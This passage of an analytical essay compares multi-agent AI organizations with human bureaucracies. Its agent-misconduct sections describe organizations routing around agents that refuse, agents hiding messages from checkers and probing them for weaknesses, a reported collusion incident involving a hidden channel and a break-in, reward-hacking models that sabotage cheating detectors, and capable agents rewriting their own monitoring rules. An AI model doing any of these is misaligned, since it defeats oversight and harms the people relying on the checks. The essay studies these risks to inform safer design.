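Ten of the 12 tasks went to a simulated consultancy, whose managers, specialists and interns emailed each other until one agent wrote a proposal for the client. Each task drew on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company or individual for conduct such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. The single agent received a list of the same roles and was told to simulate a discussion among them. Other language models then scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for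 ethics, basing the ethics score on the principles Anthropic had published for its Claude models.

The other two tasks went to a software team with a project manager and several programmers. One was to recommend news articles that would attract many views without spreading misinformation, using data in which false articles tended to be more popular. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers could score the team's programs by running them.

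With Opus 4.1, the organizations of agents did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from its loans and mentioned that poorer customers and some minorities were especially profitable. A single agent refused to target them and proposed helping customers improve their finances instead, scoring 2 for business and 7 for ethics. An organization of agents proposed finding low-income postcodes, selling loans that would keep customers refinancing, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

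Across the ten consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than organizations, partly because they refused more often and refusals usually earned very high ethics scores. When Shen and colleagues left out every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also rated single agents higher on ethics, giving them 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for organizations. Only one person rated each of the 74 proposals, but the difference is large enough that it is probably not an artifact of using language models as graders.

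The transcripts suggest three causes. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did them without considering the whole plan. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Agents that did see a problem often tried to help their colleagues by adding a warning or a compliance step instead of rejecting the plan.

On the software team, a programmer needed another agent's approval for each piece of work. In one run, an agent with no instructions about misinformation devised a method that maximized misinformation. The reviewing agent had written a more balanced method, but approved the other one without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved whatever passed. Shen and colleagues also report experiments in which simple forms of review failed to close the ethics gap, but they give no figures.

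Some of these failures look more like poor coordination than a bad trade-off. An organization can lack competence as a whole even if each member is competent. In another run, one agent promised in the documentation to minimize misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the articles most likely to be false first. Misinformation made up 88 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent. The second agent may simply have reversed the ranking by mistake, and the mistake happened to bring in more views.

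### How much depends on the model

The gap between single agents and organizations was much smaller with Opus 4.5. The table gives the change in average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when an organization replaced a single agent.

| | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
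| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | similar to Opus 4.1 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the organizations' business advantage over single agents disappeared along with their ethical disadvantage. Much of their apparent effectiveness may therefore have been a greater willingness to do what a single agent would not. In the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team, so the gap between the two settings remained. Shen and colleagues suspect that extra safety training explains the improvement, but they did not test this.

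Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, but the two OpenAI models did not. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, so its score had little room to fall in an organization. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, and its organizations were less effective than single agents. The result does not hold for every model, but it shows that a team of agents can behave badly even when a single agent behaves well. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues on similar grounds that safety tests should cover a model together with the institution it works in.

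Shen and colleagues also tried 90 consultancies with between 3 and 16 agents and different patterns of communication. Hierarchies did slightly worse on both scores, but no pattern removed the conflict between business and ethics. The share of agents told to ignore ethics made much more difference. This seems to count against the idea that good structure can replace good values. However, although the researchers varied the number of agents, their roles and whom they could email, they did not vary who had the power to stop a proposal.

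### Who can stop the work

That power may explain why the two studies' results differ. Waites designed the writing system for checking, so a draft could not go forward until both checkers had passed it. Shen and colleagues designed their consultancy to produce output, and a proposal went forward as long as an agent was willing to write it.

Suppose each of five agents would object to a harmful request 60 per cent of the time, and their objections are independent. If a single objection stops the work, the team refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests. If the work stops only when all five object, the team refuses 8 per cent. The first team is much safer than a single agent and the second is much more dangerous, even though the agents have the same values in both. If the agents are so alike that they always object together, both teams refuse 60 per cent, so the rule makes no difference.

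Letting any agent stop the work means that more harmless requests are blocked. If five agents each object to 5 per cent of harmless requests, independently of one another, together they will block 23 per cent of them. A company that wants fast results will be tempted to let its agents work around objectors, as the consultancy's agents did without being told to.

A veto also helps only if its holder knows what to look for. The software team's reviewers could reject code, but they had work of their own and judged the code mainly by whether it passed the tests. The Corroborator's only job was to check whether the sources supported each claim, which is a clear standard. The consultancy's agents could not determine as clearly from any document whether a loan was exploitative.

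The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used different tasks and measures, and different models for their main results. Waites's models came from the same generation as Opus 4.5, which behaved well in Shen and colleagues' consultancy without any special checks. The writing system's good behaviour may therefore be due more to its models than to its structure.

### Sharing information without sharing mistakes

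Even agents that want to cooperate may need to keep some findings from each other. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) argues that cooperation and reliable judgement are separate problems, and that solving one can make the other worse. Agents that share their findings can divide the work and build on each other's results, but they can also settle too early on the same wrong answer.

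For example, suppose one of the invoice checkers sees the other's verdict first and copies it half the time. Each checker still misses 10 per cent of errors, so neither looks worse when tested alone. But together they now miss 5.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the same as if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

Törnberg proposes seven principles for institutions made up of AI agents. Agents that benefit from a shared resource should contribute to it. Authority should be open to challenge, and different functions should be separate. Judgements should be independent, and the institution should reward criticism and act on it. People should set the overall purposes and revise the rules as they learn how agents respond. His main example is scientific publishing, where AI agents would earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them to submit their own. Reviewers would come from different operators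 and, where possible, different model families, and each would record a verdict before seeing the others'.

Several of these principles conflict. If reviews earn credits, agents may write shallow reviews to collect them, just as teachers paid by test scores may neglect everything else. If editors gain authority from past performance, they may avoid unpopular judgements. Törnberg runs a journal for AI agents that follows some of the principles, but he reports no experiment. He proposes giving matched groups of agents the same work under different rules, which would provide the comparison that Waites lacked.

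Many of the agents in Shen and colleagues' study failed because they knew too little. For example, the programmer agent that maximized misinformation had no instructions about misinformation. This suggests one refinement. An organization could tell every agent the purpose of the work and the limits on it, but hide each checker's verdict from the other checkers until all have decided. The checkers would then judge independently and still know what to check for.

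### Agents that want to defeat the structure

Neither experiment included agents that were trying to get past the checks. Waites's agents had instructions to be accurate. Shen and colleagues told some agents to ignore ethics, but did not ask them to deceive a reviewer or hide anything from the rest of the organization. The results therefore concern mistakes, neglect and bad instructions, and provide little evidence about an agent with a plan of its own.

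Unlike a careless agent, such an agent could look for errors that both checkers miss, or hide a message to a checker inside the draft. It could also keep submitting drafts until one passes. If each dishonest draft independently has a 1 per cent chance of passing both checks, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is 63 per cent. Waites's system also gives the writer the reasons each draft failed. This feedback helps an honest writer, but a dishonest one could use it to find the checkers' weaknesses. A system designed to handle dishonest agents would therefore need to limit attempts and investigate repeated failures.

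The agents could also collude, as the AI-run firms did in the simulated market. In 2026, OpenAI's agents built a hidden channel during security tests on which they were supposed to work in isolation. According to Törnberg, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, which they hoped would give them information about the tests. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that one agent justified continuing by saying that its peers were doing it, and that there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. However, OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring systems for these tests, so the incident does not show how the agents would have behaved if monitored.

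Anderson recommends that monitors come from a different model family than the agents they watch. Gorbett and colleagues found that this hardly reduces ordinary shared errors, but Anderson is concerned about a different danger. If something in a shared workplace can turn one copy of a model against its instructions, it may turn every copy at once, including any copy serving as the monitor.

Dividing work can also help an attacker. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and given them to separate Claude agents. Each agent knew too little to do the whole job, as separation of duties requires, but also too little to recognize the crime. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors which examine one agent at a time miss such attacks. Some checker must therefore see all the pieces. Its owner could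 allow it only to stop the work and report a problem, so that it doesn't become the all-powerful agent that the division was meant to avoid. The owner could not be whoever divides the work, since in this case the hackers divided it.

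## What officials' own values add to the rules

The hackers who split up their espionage relied on each agent to finish its piece without asking what the whole was for. People in offices also divide up work, but they sometimes ask about its purpose, and then they may bend a rule, object or refuse. People have long disagreed about whether institutions are better off with such staff, and the dispute has reopened because institutions could now use AIs that never do any of these things.

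### Weber's ideal official

The German sociologist Max Weber's ideal official carries out even orders he thinks are mistaken. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) explain in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that citizens in a democracy can accept the power of unelected officials only if those officials reliably do what the elected legislators decided. Hierarchy, written procedure and narrow job descriptions help keep officials reliable, and they also make the work easy to inspect. In exchange for giving up discretion, the official gets a secure job, steady promotion and little blame for decisions that followed the rules.

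This official is not quite value-neutral, because he sets his convictions aside out of a sense of duty, which Weber called moral discipline. Weber also expected him to object to an order he thought wrong, and to obey only if his superior insisted.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Gwan Yu Tjiook's post for the Dutch research network 4TU.Ethics, sets out the case that an AI system would make a better official than any person, then argues against it. Weber promised stable and predictable decisions, protection from corruption and a fair distribution of public money, provided that officials stick to the rules and stay neutral. People find that hard. A program has no relatives bidding for contracts and no grudges against applicants, and it can apply the same rule to every file.

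An AI system is also easier to examine than an official. An auditor can submit the same application twice with only the name changed, a test that would fail with an official who remembered the first one. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that expert agencies have become too complicated for courts and legislatures to follow, so oversight has turned into ever more procedure. Changing one number in the American government's limit on fine particles in the air took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. Caputo thinks AI could help agencies get through such work, and help courts and the public question the result. He would make agencies document each system's purpose, testing and versions, and go through a new legal process whenever an update in effect changed the rule a system applies.

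That is a strong case, at least when the rule is clear and the facts are on file. Current models are somewhat inconsistent, because rewording a request can change the answer. But a government only has to show that its software is more consistent than the staff it replaces.

### Albania's minister for procurement

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, an AI assistant, would be the minister for public procurement. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella was to assess every bid independently and make public tenders "100% free of corruption". Tirana Times reported that Rama presented it as immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. The outlet also reported that the president's decree made Rama responsible for Diella, so a human is legally accountable for what it does.

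Nearly a year later, the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, and prosecutors were investigating the heads of the agency that built it. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. The agency's director and deputy director faced charges, although nobody had yet been indicted. Prosecutors also suspect that somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened him with death to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect ones.

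Even if every allegation is true, nobody bribed Diella. But a corrupt official who can't bribe the evaluator can still write the tender so that only one firm qualifies, change the evaluator's instructions, or scare off other bidders before they submit offers. Using software with no desires as the evaluator leaves one fewer person worth bribing, but it makes bribing the people who control the software more worthwhile.

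Rama has since moved some way towards human checking. In November 2026 he announced a second system, Gjoni, which is to handle some procurement processes alongside Diella. As the news site Albeu reported in *Pas “Diellës”, krijohet “Gjoni”* (2026), he promised that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand, and that the process would not be confined to Diella's screen. These were still plans, so there is no series of AI-judged tenders that could show whether corruption has fallen.

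### A rule without a hardship clause

The system behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal came close to the machine that Weber described. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, covers its history. From 2005 the tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare. The year before, the Council of State, which advises on legislation, had recommended a hardship clause to let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet declined, in effect because an office paying so many benefits should run like a machine, and exceptions would disrupt it. Parliament considered adding the clause and then passed the law without it.

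The authority came to apply an approach that a later committee called "all or nothing". A missing signature, an error in one week's timesheet or a small unpaid part of the parents' own contribution could cost a family the whole year's allowance. Suppose childcare cost 12,000 euros, the allowance was 10,000, and the parents could prove they had paid 11,500. The authority would reclaim all 10,000 euros, rather than the roughly 420 it would have reclaimed under a proportionate rule. If it also suspected malice or gross negligence, it refused a personal repayment plan and demanded the money in 24 equal monthly instalments, about 420 euros each in this example. Families who could not pay risked losing their cars and homes.

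The statute required only some of this. It said that a parent who had to repay owed the full amount, but no article required the signature, and the inquiry blamed the administrative courts for applying the law ruthlessly, beyond what it prescribed. In October 2019 the highest of those courts changed its reading and allowed proportionate repayment, without any change to the statute. For most of a decade, then, officials and judges had treated this severity as compulsory when they could have avoided it.

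In 2013 the tax authority received 25 million euros for additional checks, on condition that it recoup that sum every year by cutting wrongly paid benefits. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that such targets gave officials a reason to look for fraud even where there was none, and that the state had stopped distinguishing fraud from honest mistakes.

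The office already had some kind officials. In August 2013 officials at the social affairs ministry reported that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who had been misled by advertisements for "free childcare". Sandra Palmen, then a civil servant, urged ministers in 2017 to compensate the victims and was ignored, according to Dutch News' *Former civil servant takes over child benefit scandal portfolio* (2024), which reported that she had taken charge of compensating them. These officials could see that the rule was producing bad results, which a value-neutral system told to check signatures would have had no reason to notice. But they had no power to make an exception, and the people who had that power did not consult them. The officials' values would have helped much more if the rules had included a hardship clause they could apply.

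Australia's Robodebt scheme needed even less human involvement. Software took a benefit recipient's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months with no income, would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the thirteen fortnights for which they had truthfully reported nothing. Staff had previously treated such a mismatch as a reason to investigate, but Robodebt treated it as a debt unless the recipient could disprove it.

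Under the Robodebt scheme, the government wrongly recovered more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The scheme applied its arithmetic faithfully but was unlawful, and a royal commission heard that officials had ignored serious legal doubts about it. The commission called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the prime minister's statement on the findings (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The law already provided a way to stop the harm, but nobody in charge cared enough to apply it.

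### Staff who can refuse

Sometimes the rules are adequate and the danger comes from the person giving the orders. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators got in anyway and voted within hours to end it. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Most of them did not openly disobey, but they acted slowly enough for the vote to go ahead.

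An order that needs many people is easier to block than an order to a machine, because people can refuse. Suppose an unlawful plan needs fifty officials, each of whom would independently comply with a probability of 90 per cent. The chance that all fifty comply is about half of one per cent. If software that always complies replaces 45 of them, the chance rises to 59 per cent, even though the five remaining officials are as likely to refuse as before. Real officials do not decide independently, and a ruler can dismiss a refuser and try the next person, so the real protection is weaker than in this example, though each dismissal takes time and warns other people.

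Schmitz and Bryson make a related argument about the ordinary civil service, which carries out laws but also keeps the state stable when governments change policy abruptly. They draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who holds that this stability comes from the variety of officials' moral outlooks. Strict and lenient officials correct each other, and some officials will question an instruction or blow the whistle. Giving their work to AI would reduce that variety and could leave the service less able to resist extreme policies, even ones adopted by legitimate means. Unlike the shared errors of copied checkers, this problem may arise even when every copy is working perfectly.

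Something like this is happening in the United States now. Caputo reports that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", while the government was cutting its staff and making some career officials removable at will. He does not claim that AI has replaced the officials who might have refused.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, takes the argument much further. In the paper's account, economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, through votes and purchases, and partly because these institutions depend on people. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a firm needs workers and customers with wages to spend, so neither can neglect people's welfare very far without harming itself.

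If AI systems do most of this work more cheaply, that dependence weakens. A firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that does not, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues expect the deliberate controls to weaken too. People with less economic power have less influence on politics and culture, and a government that can raise revenue and keep order without them has less reason to keep their votes meaningful. This could happen even if every AI system were Weber's perfect official and none seized power or disobeyed anyone.

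This argument is a serious challenge to the claim that good rules are enough, because it concerns what keeps the rules good. Kant's devils accept laws that bind them all because they need one another. A ruling group served by obedient machines would not need anyone else, and might rewrite a well-designed constitution with little resistance.

The argument's scope is less certain. States have often treated people badly while depending on their labour, as under slavery, and many now look after pensioners and disabled people whose work they do not need. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, perhaps because its institutions were already strong. So a state's dependence on its people is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to treat them well. Kulveit and colleagues need only the weaker claim that dependence has been one of the reasons states do so, and that removing it everywhere at once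 would be an untested risk.

Developers could build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders. This would restore part of the check that officials' own values provide, and possibly a very reliable part, since a model would not comply out of fear of losing a pension, as an official might. But a million copies of one model would tend to refuse or obey together, and whoever controls the training could remove the refusal from all of them in one update, much faster than anyone could retrain an army.

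### Effort that nobody measures

Values may also keep people working hard when no supervisor can see them. Huang and colleagues proved that prosocial agents do better under incomplete contracts, which gives a reason to expect this, and a large experiment in Zambia tested a similar idea.

In 2010 the Zambian government created a new job, community health assistant, which involved visiting households in remote areas with little supervision. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) describes the recruitment. Posters advertised the chance to serve one's community in half of 48 districts, chosen at random, and a career in the rest. Everyone hired got the same training, salary and prospects, so any later difference between the two groups' work had to come from who had applied and been chosen.

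The career posters did attract applicants who were less prosocial on average. Yet the assistants hired through them visited 29 per cent more households and organized more than twice as many community meetings, for no extra pay. In the areas they served, the share of underweight young children fell by about a quarter compared with the other districts.

The less prosocial applicants were mostly the less able ones, and few of them got the job. The people whom the career posters attracted and the panels hired were more talented than the recruits in the other districts and just as prosocial. The study therefore shows what competence adds when goodwill is held roughly constant, but not whether able people who cared nothing for their patients would have done as well, because there were hardly any to observe. A government can still advertise the rewards of a job without filling it with people who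 care only about those rewards, provided it screens applicants carefully.

Paying or fining people once they are in the job is a separate question. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and when some came late, a teacher had to stay. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents more than ten minutes late. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels. The other four centres changed nothing.

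In the first few weeks of the fine, lateness rose until about twice as many parents were coming late as before. By Becker's reasoning, it should have fallen at least slightly, because being late now cost more. The six centres dropped the fine twelve weeks after introducing it, but lateness stayed high for the remaining month or so of the study. There was no such change at the centres without fines.

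One explanation, suggested by the paper's title, is that parents had felt they were imposing on the teacher, and once there was a price they felt they were buying a service. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were often late, and might have feared that the centre would expel their child. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. A purely selfish parent would then come late more often, and would keep doing so after the fine ended, having learned that the centre was lenient. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also does not show that fines fail in general, since a fine of 200 shekels would probably have led parents to collect their children by four.

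In *The Moral Economy* (2016), the economist Samuel Bowles collects many results of this kind and argues that incentives can weaken good motives in several ways. An incentive can make the person who set it seem distrustful or greedy. It can lead people to consider what they will gain instead of what is right. It can feel like control, which people resent. Over time, living under incentives may also teach people to be more selfish. Bowles doesn't conclude that incentives are bad. When Ireland put a small tax on plastic bags in 2002, after a publicity campaign about litter, bag use fell by more than 90 per cent within weeks. He thinks the tax worked with people's motives because they understood and shared its purpose.

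Some of these mechanisms have no obvious counterpart in an AI system. There is little reason to think that a language model resents being monitored. A model without memory also could not repeat the last part of the Haifa result, because once its owner deleted the fine from its instructions, it would have no record of the fine.

How a situation looks to the agent is more likely to matter, because a model's behaviour depends heavily on the kind of situation its instructions suggest. The best evidence comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), in which Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat the automatic tests. After learning to cheat, the model also behaved worse outside the tasks, and sometimes sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers repeated the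 training but told the model in the prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated as much as before, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

The same rewards for the same actions thus had very different effects on the model's general conduct, depending on what the actions seemed to mean. That resembles Bowles's account of framing more than anything in Becker's. It suggests that developers who train a model under penalties should consider what the model may infer from the penalties as well as what they deter. It is still unclear whether a fine in the prompt of a finished agent can weaken its good habits. The drop that Huang and colleagues saw in one game when contracts were enforced may have been chance. A closer copy of the Haifa study would be inexpensive. Researchers could give agents a duty that nobody checks, add a small fine for neglecting part of it,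 and see whether the agents still do the rest.

### The case against officials' judgement

The drawback of letting officials act on their values is that the outcome of a citizen's case can depend on which official decides it. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, documents an extreme case. In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5 per cent chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another, although both were applying the same law. An applicant assigned to the first judge would have had good reason to prefer an AI decision maker.

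Officials can override a sound procedure even when their motives are generous. The Dutch government expected to compensate a few thousand victims of the benefits scandal but ended up paying 44,000 people. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) reports that sources involved in the operation told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them had not been victims. These parents had qualified because the authority had supposedly stopped their allowance without first sending a letter. Records of the letters existed, and officials warned from the start that many of the parents had received one. The responsible politicians blocked the use of the records and decided to believe the parents. At 30,000 euros or more each, the mistaken payments would come to at least 600 million euros.

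The finance ministry did not explicitly deny this, though it said that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. The sources attribute the decision largely to fear of appearing unjust a second time, a somewhat different motive from compassion. The government had replaced a rule under which officials disbelieved parents over trivial matters with one under which they believed parents even against the evidence. In both periods some officials saw the error and warned about it, but their superiors ignored them.

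Discretion is also hard to challenge. A citizen can appeal when an official misapplies a rule, but it is difficult to appeal a decision that depended on the official's mood. The same power that lets officials quietly obstruct a cruel policy also lets them obstruct one that most voters chose.

Removing people from the process does not necessarily remove bias. The software that selected parents in the Netherlands for checks learned from past applications and used dozens of indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The data protection agency found it discriminatory. A biased model affects more people than a biased official because it is used in every case, not only those one official handles.

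The better answer to the objection is to define when officials may use their judgement. A hardship clause tells them when they may depart from the rule, and a duty to record the reason lets a court check whether they did so fairly. AI could reduce the work this takes. A system could apply the ordinary rule and refer every case in which the penalty far exceeded the error to a person. But somebody still has to decide that a penalty twenty times the size of the error is too much, because the rule doesn't specify this. The person reviewing these cases must also stay attentive, since an official who approves whatever the system recommends contributes no judgement. Tjiook cites research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice even against one's own judgement.

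### How two developers weigh rules against judgement

Companies that build AI systems face the same choice, and the two best-known documents on how a model should behave tend toward different answers.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic writes that it generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. It grants that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to talk a model out of. But rules don't cover every situation, and Anthropic also worries about what a model learns from following one rigidly, which is Bowles's point about framing applied to training. For example, if Claude were trained always to recommend professional help when someone discussed their feelings, even when that didn't help the person, it might come to see itself as an entity that cares more about covering itself than about people.

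Anthropic keeps rules for cases where an error would be too serious or manipulation too likely. It absolutely prohibits seven things, including helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties and helping anyone seize illegitimate and extreme power over society. Anthropic argues, almost exactly as in the argument above about soldiers and officials, that takeovers have needed many people's cooperation and AI could make those people unnecessary, so Claude should count itself among the "many hands" and refuse. It also asks Claude, for now, to put human oversight ahead of its other ethical views. Claude may object or decline to take part, but it may not lie to its overseers, sabotage a task or resist being shut down.

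The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec are built around a chain of command. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then those from the user, and finally defaults that either of them can change. Within that order, the model should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, but have no further goals of its own. OpenAI tells it not to act as an enforcer of law or morality, and not to try to benefit humanity directly unless someone instructs it to. Like Anthropic, OpenAI sets limits that no customer can remove, including a ban on helping with persecution or mass surveillance.

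OpenAI's model is nearer to Weber's official, with a short list of orders it must refuse. Anthropic's is nearer to a professional with a conscience who has agreed not to act on it alone. In everyday use the difference is smaller than it sounds, because both companies need judgement to apply their rules and rules to limit that judgement. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 300,000 requests in which two reasonable principles conflicted. Twelve leading models gave markedly different answers to over 70,000 of them. Models asked to judge whether an answer complied with OpenAI's spec also often disagreed with one another. Even OpenAI's spec, the more rule-bound of the two companies' documents, leaves much to the values the model has learned.

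Both documents steer a model away from whistleblowing when its warnings are ignored. OpenAI rules it out as a goal, and Anthropic asks Claude to essentially rule out unauthorized whistleblowing for now, because Anthropic does not yet trust the model's judgement enough and society has no procedures for receiving such reports. Both restrictions are reasonable for systems that can be fooled by a forged memo. But under either one, a model working in the Dutch tax office in 2017 would have been in about the same position as Sandra Palmen. It could have told its superiors that the policy was wrong, but could not have done much more if they ignored it.

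## When decision makers are more capable than those who check them

Sandra Palmen's superiors ignored her warning, but they could have checked it. People may be unable to check what a much more capable AI system tells them, whether it is warning them or deceiving them. Audits, contracts and divided roles depend on somebody noticing misconduct, which becomes harder as the capability gap widens.

### When misconduct starts to pay

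Under Becker's condition, a penalty deters a self-interested agent only if the penalty times the chance of detection exceeds the gain. An agent might gain 4 from misconduct and lose 10 if its overseers catch it. If they catch it half the time, the expected penalty is 5, so the agent does better to behave. If the agent gets better at hiding misconduct and detection falls to 25 per cent, the expected penalty falls to 2.5, and the penalty would have to exceed 16 to deter it.

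A more capable agent may also find more profitable offences. The table gives the amount that the penalty has to exceed.

| Chance of detection | Gain of 4 | Gain of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 16 |
| 25% | 16 | 32 |
| 10% | 40 | 80 |
| 1% | 400 | 800 |

Few agents have that much to lose. If the harshest available penalty is 20, a gain of 4 is worth the risk whenever detection is below 20 per cent. More frequent audits raise detection only until the auditors check everything. If they recognize just 15 per cent of the misconduct they look at, detection cannot exceed 15 per cent.

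The overseers could still limit how much the agent can gain from misconduct. If an offence has a 15 per cent chance of being detected and the penalty is 20, the expected penalty is 3, which deters any offence worth less than 3 to the agent. But an agent that can gain so little from misconduct probably has too little freedom to do much useful work.

With a value-neutral agent, the capability gap matters for a different reason. Overseers who cannot follow the agent's work will miss its mistakes and will not learn that their instructions need correcting.

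### Changing the rules instead of breaking them

A capable agent may also talk its way out of a penalty after being caught. With a 50 per cent chance of detection and a penalty of 10, the agent gains on average from misconduct if it escapes the penalty more than one in every five times it is caught.

Getting the rule repealed is even better for the agent. If it could then gain 4 a year for ten years, it would be worth spending up to 40 on repeal, even though the penalty deters each offence. Persuading people to change a rule is usually legal, so there may be nothing to punish.

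Robert Moses never won an election, yet from the 1920s to the 1960s he decided where many of the New York region's parks, bridges and motorways went. According to Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974), Moses was exceptionally good at drafting laws, and he wrote himself powers that the legislators who voted for them did not notice. His bridge authority was supposed to collect tolls until it had paid off its bonds, and then close. Moses drafted an amendment that let it keep issuing new bonds, so it never had to close. He also wrote the authority's powers into its contracts with the bondholders. Because the American constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts, the mayor and the legislature could no longer easily take those powers back.

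An auditor would have found little to penalize in any of this. Moses lost his position in 1968, when Governor Nelson Rockefeller merged the bridge authority into a new state agency. The bondholders could have fought the merger in court, but the bank representing them, whose president was the governor's brother, settled.

An AI agent could follow a similar path by drafting its company's monitoring policy, summarizing the audit reports that executives read, or advising them on which checks cost too much. A company can forbid agents to work on the rules that bind them. But if it has another AI system draft those rules, someone still has to understand the draft, and the example of New York's legislators shows that having the chance to read it isn't enough.

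### Options nobody thought to forbid

An able agent sometimes doesn't need to hide its actions or change the rules, because the rule-makers could not have imagined what it would do. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants have got humans to serve them. If the ants reward humans for killing anteaters, the humans may breed anteaters on farms, release them near the colonies, and kill them for the reward. The ants could not have forbidden this, since they have no concept of a farm. If the ants instead allow only actions they can recognize, the humans can lead an infected ant away from the colony but cannot develop a drug against the fungus that is destroying the colony.

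AI systems may never be as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, but the trade-off also arises with a smaller gap in capability. A list of forbidden acts leaves out any that its writers didn't think of, and limiting an AI to a list of permitted acts gives up much of the benefit of using a more capable system.

Economists' partial answer is to pay the agent a fixed share of what it produces. Suppose the agent gets 20 per cent of the output, and the best method the principal knows about produces 60 at a cost to the agent of 2. The agent then earns 12 − 2 = 10. It will switch to a secret method only if it earns at least 10 that way. Even if the secret method costs the agent nothing, it must therefore produce at least 50 on average, so the principal keeps at least 40 without needing to know what the method is.

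Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that such a contract is the best available when the principal does not know what the agent can do. But the UK AI Security Institute points out in its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* that the result assumes no available action could severely harm the principal. Suppose a secret method costs the agent nothing and produces 100 nine times out of ten, but otherwise causes a loss of 1,000 that the agent cannot pay. The agent prefers this method because it expects to earn 18, even though the principal expects to lose 28.

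### Abler agents with the wrong aim

In that example, the principal would have been better off with an agent not capable enough to find the secret method. Working out when this is true in general requires measuring capability separately from alignment. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) does this for games in which several principals each delegate their decisions to their own agent.

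An agent's capability score measures how far it gets from its worst available payoff towards its best, given what the others do. The payoffs are judged by the agent's own preferences. An agent that always picks its worst option scores 0, and one that always picks its best scores 1. The alignment score compares the agent's preferences with its principal's, with 1 for identical preferences and 0 for exactly opposite ones. An agent can have any combination of the two scores.

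In their example, two self-driving cars can each take the motorway or a scenic beach road. Each car's payoff rises with speed and falls with congestion. The first car's passenger would rather see the beach. Each pair of payoffs lists the first car's or passenger's payoff first.

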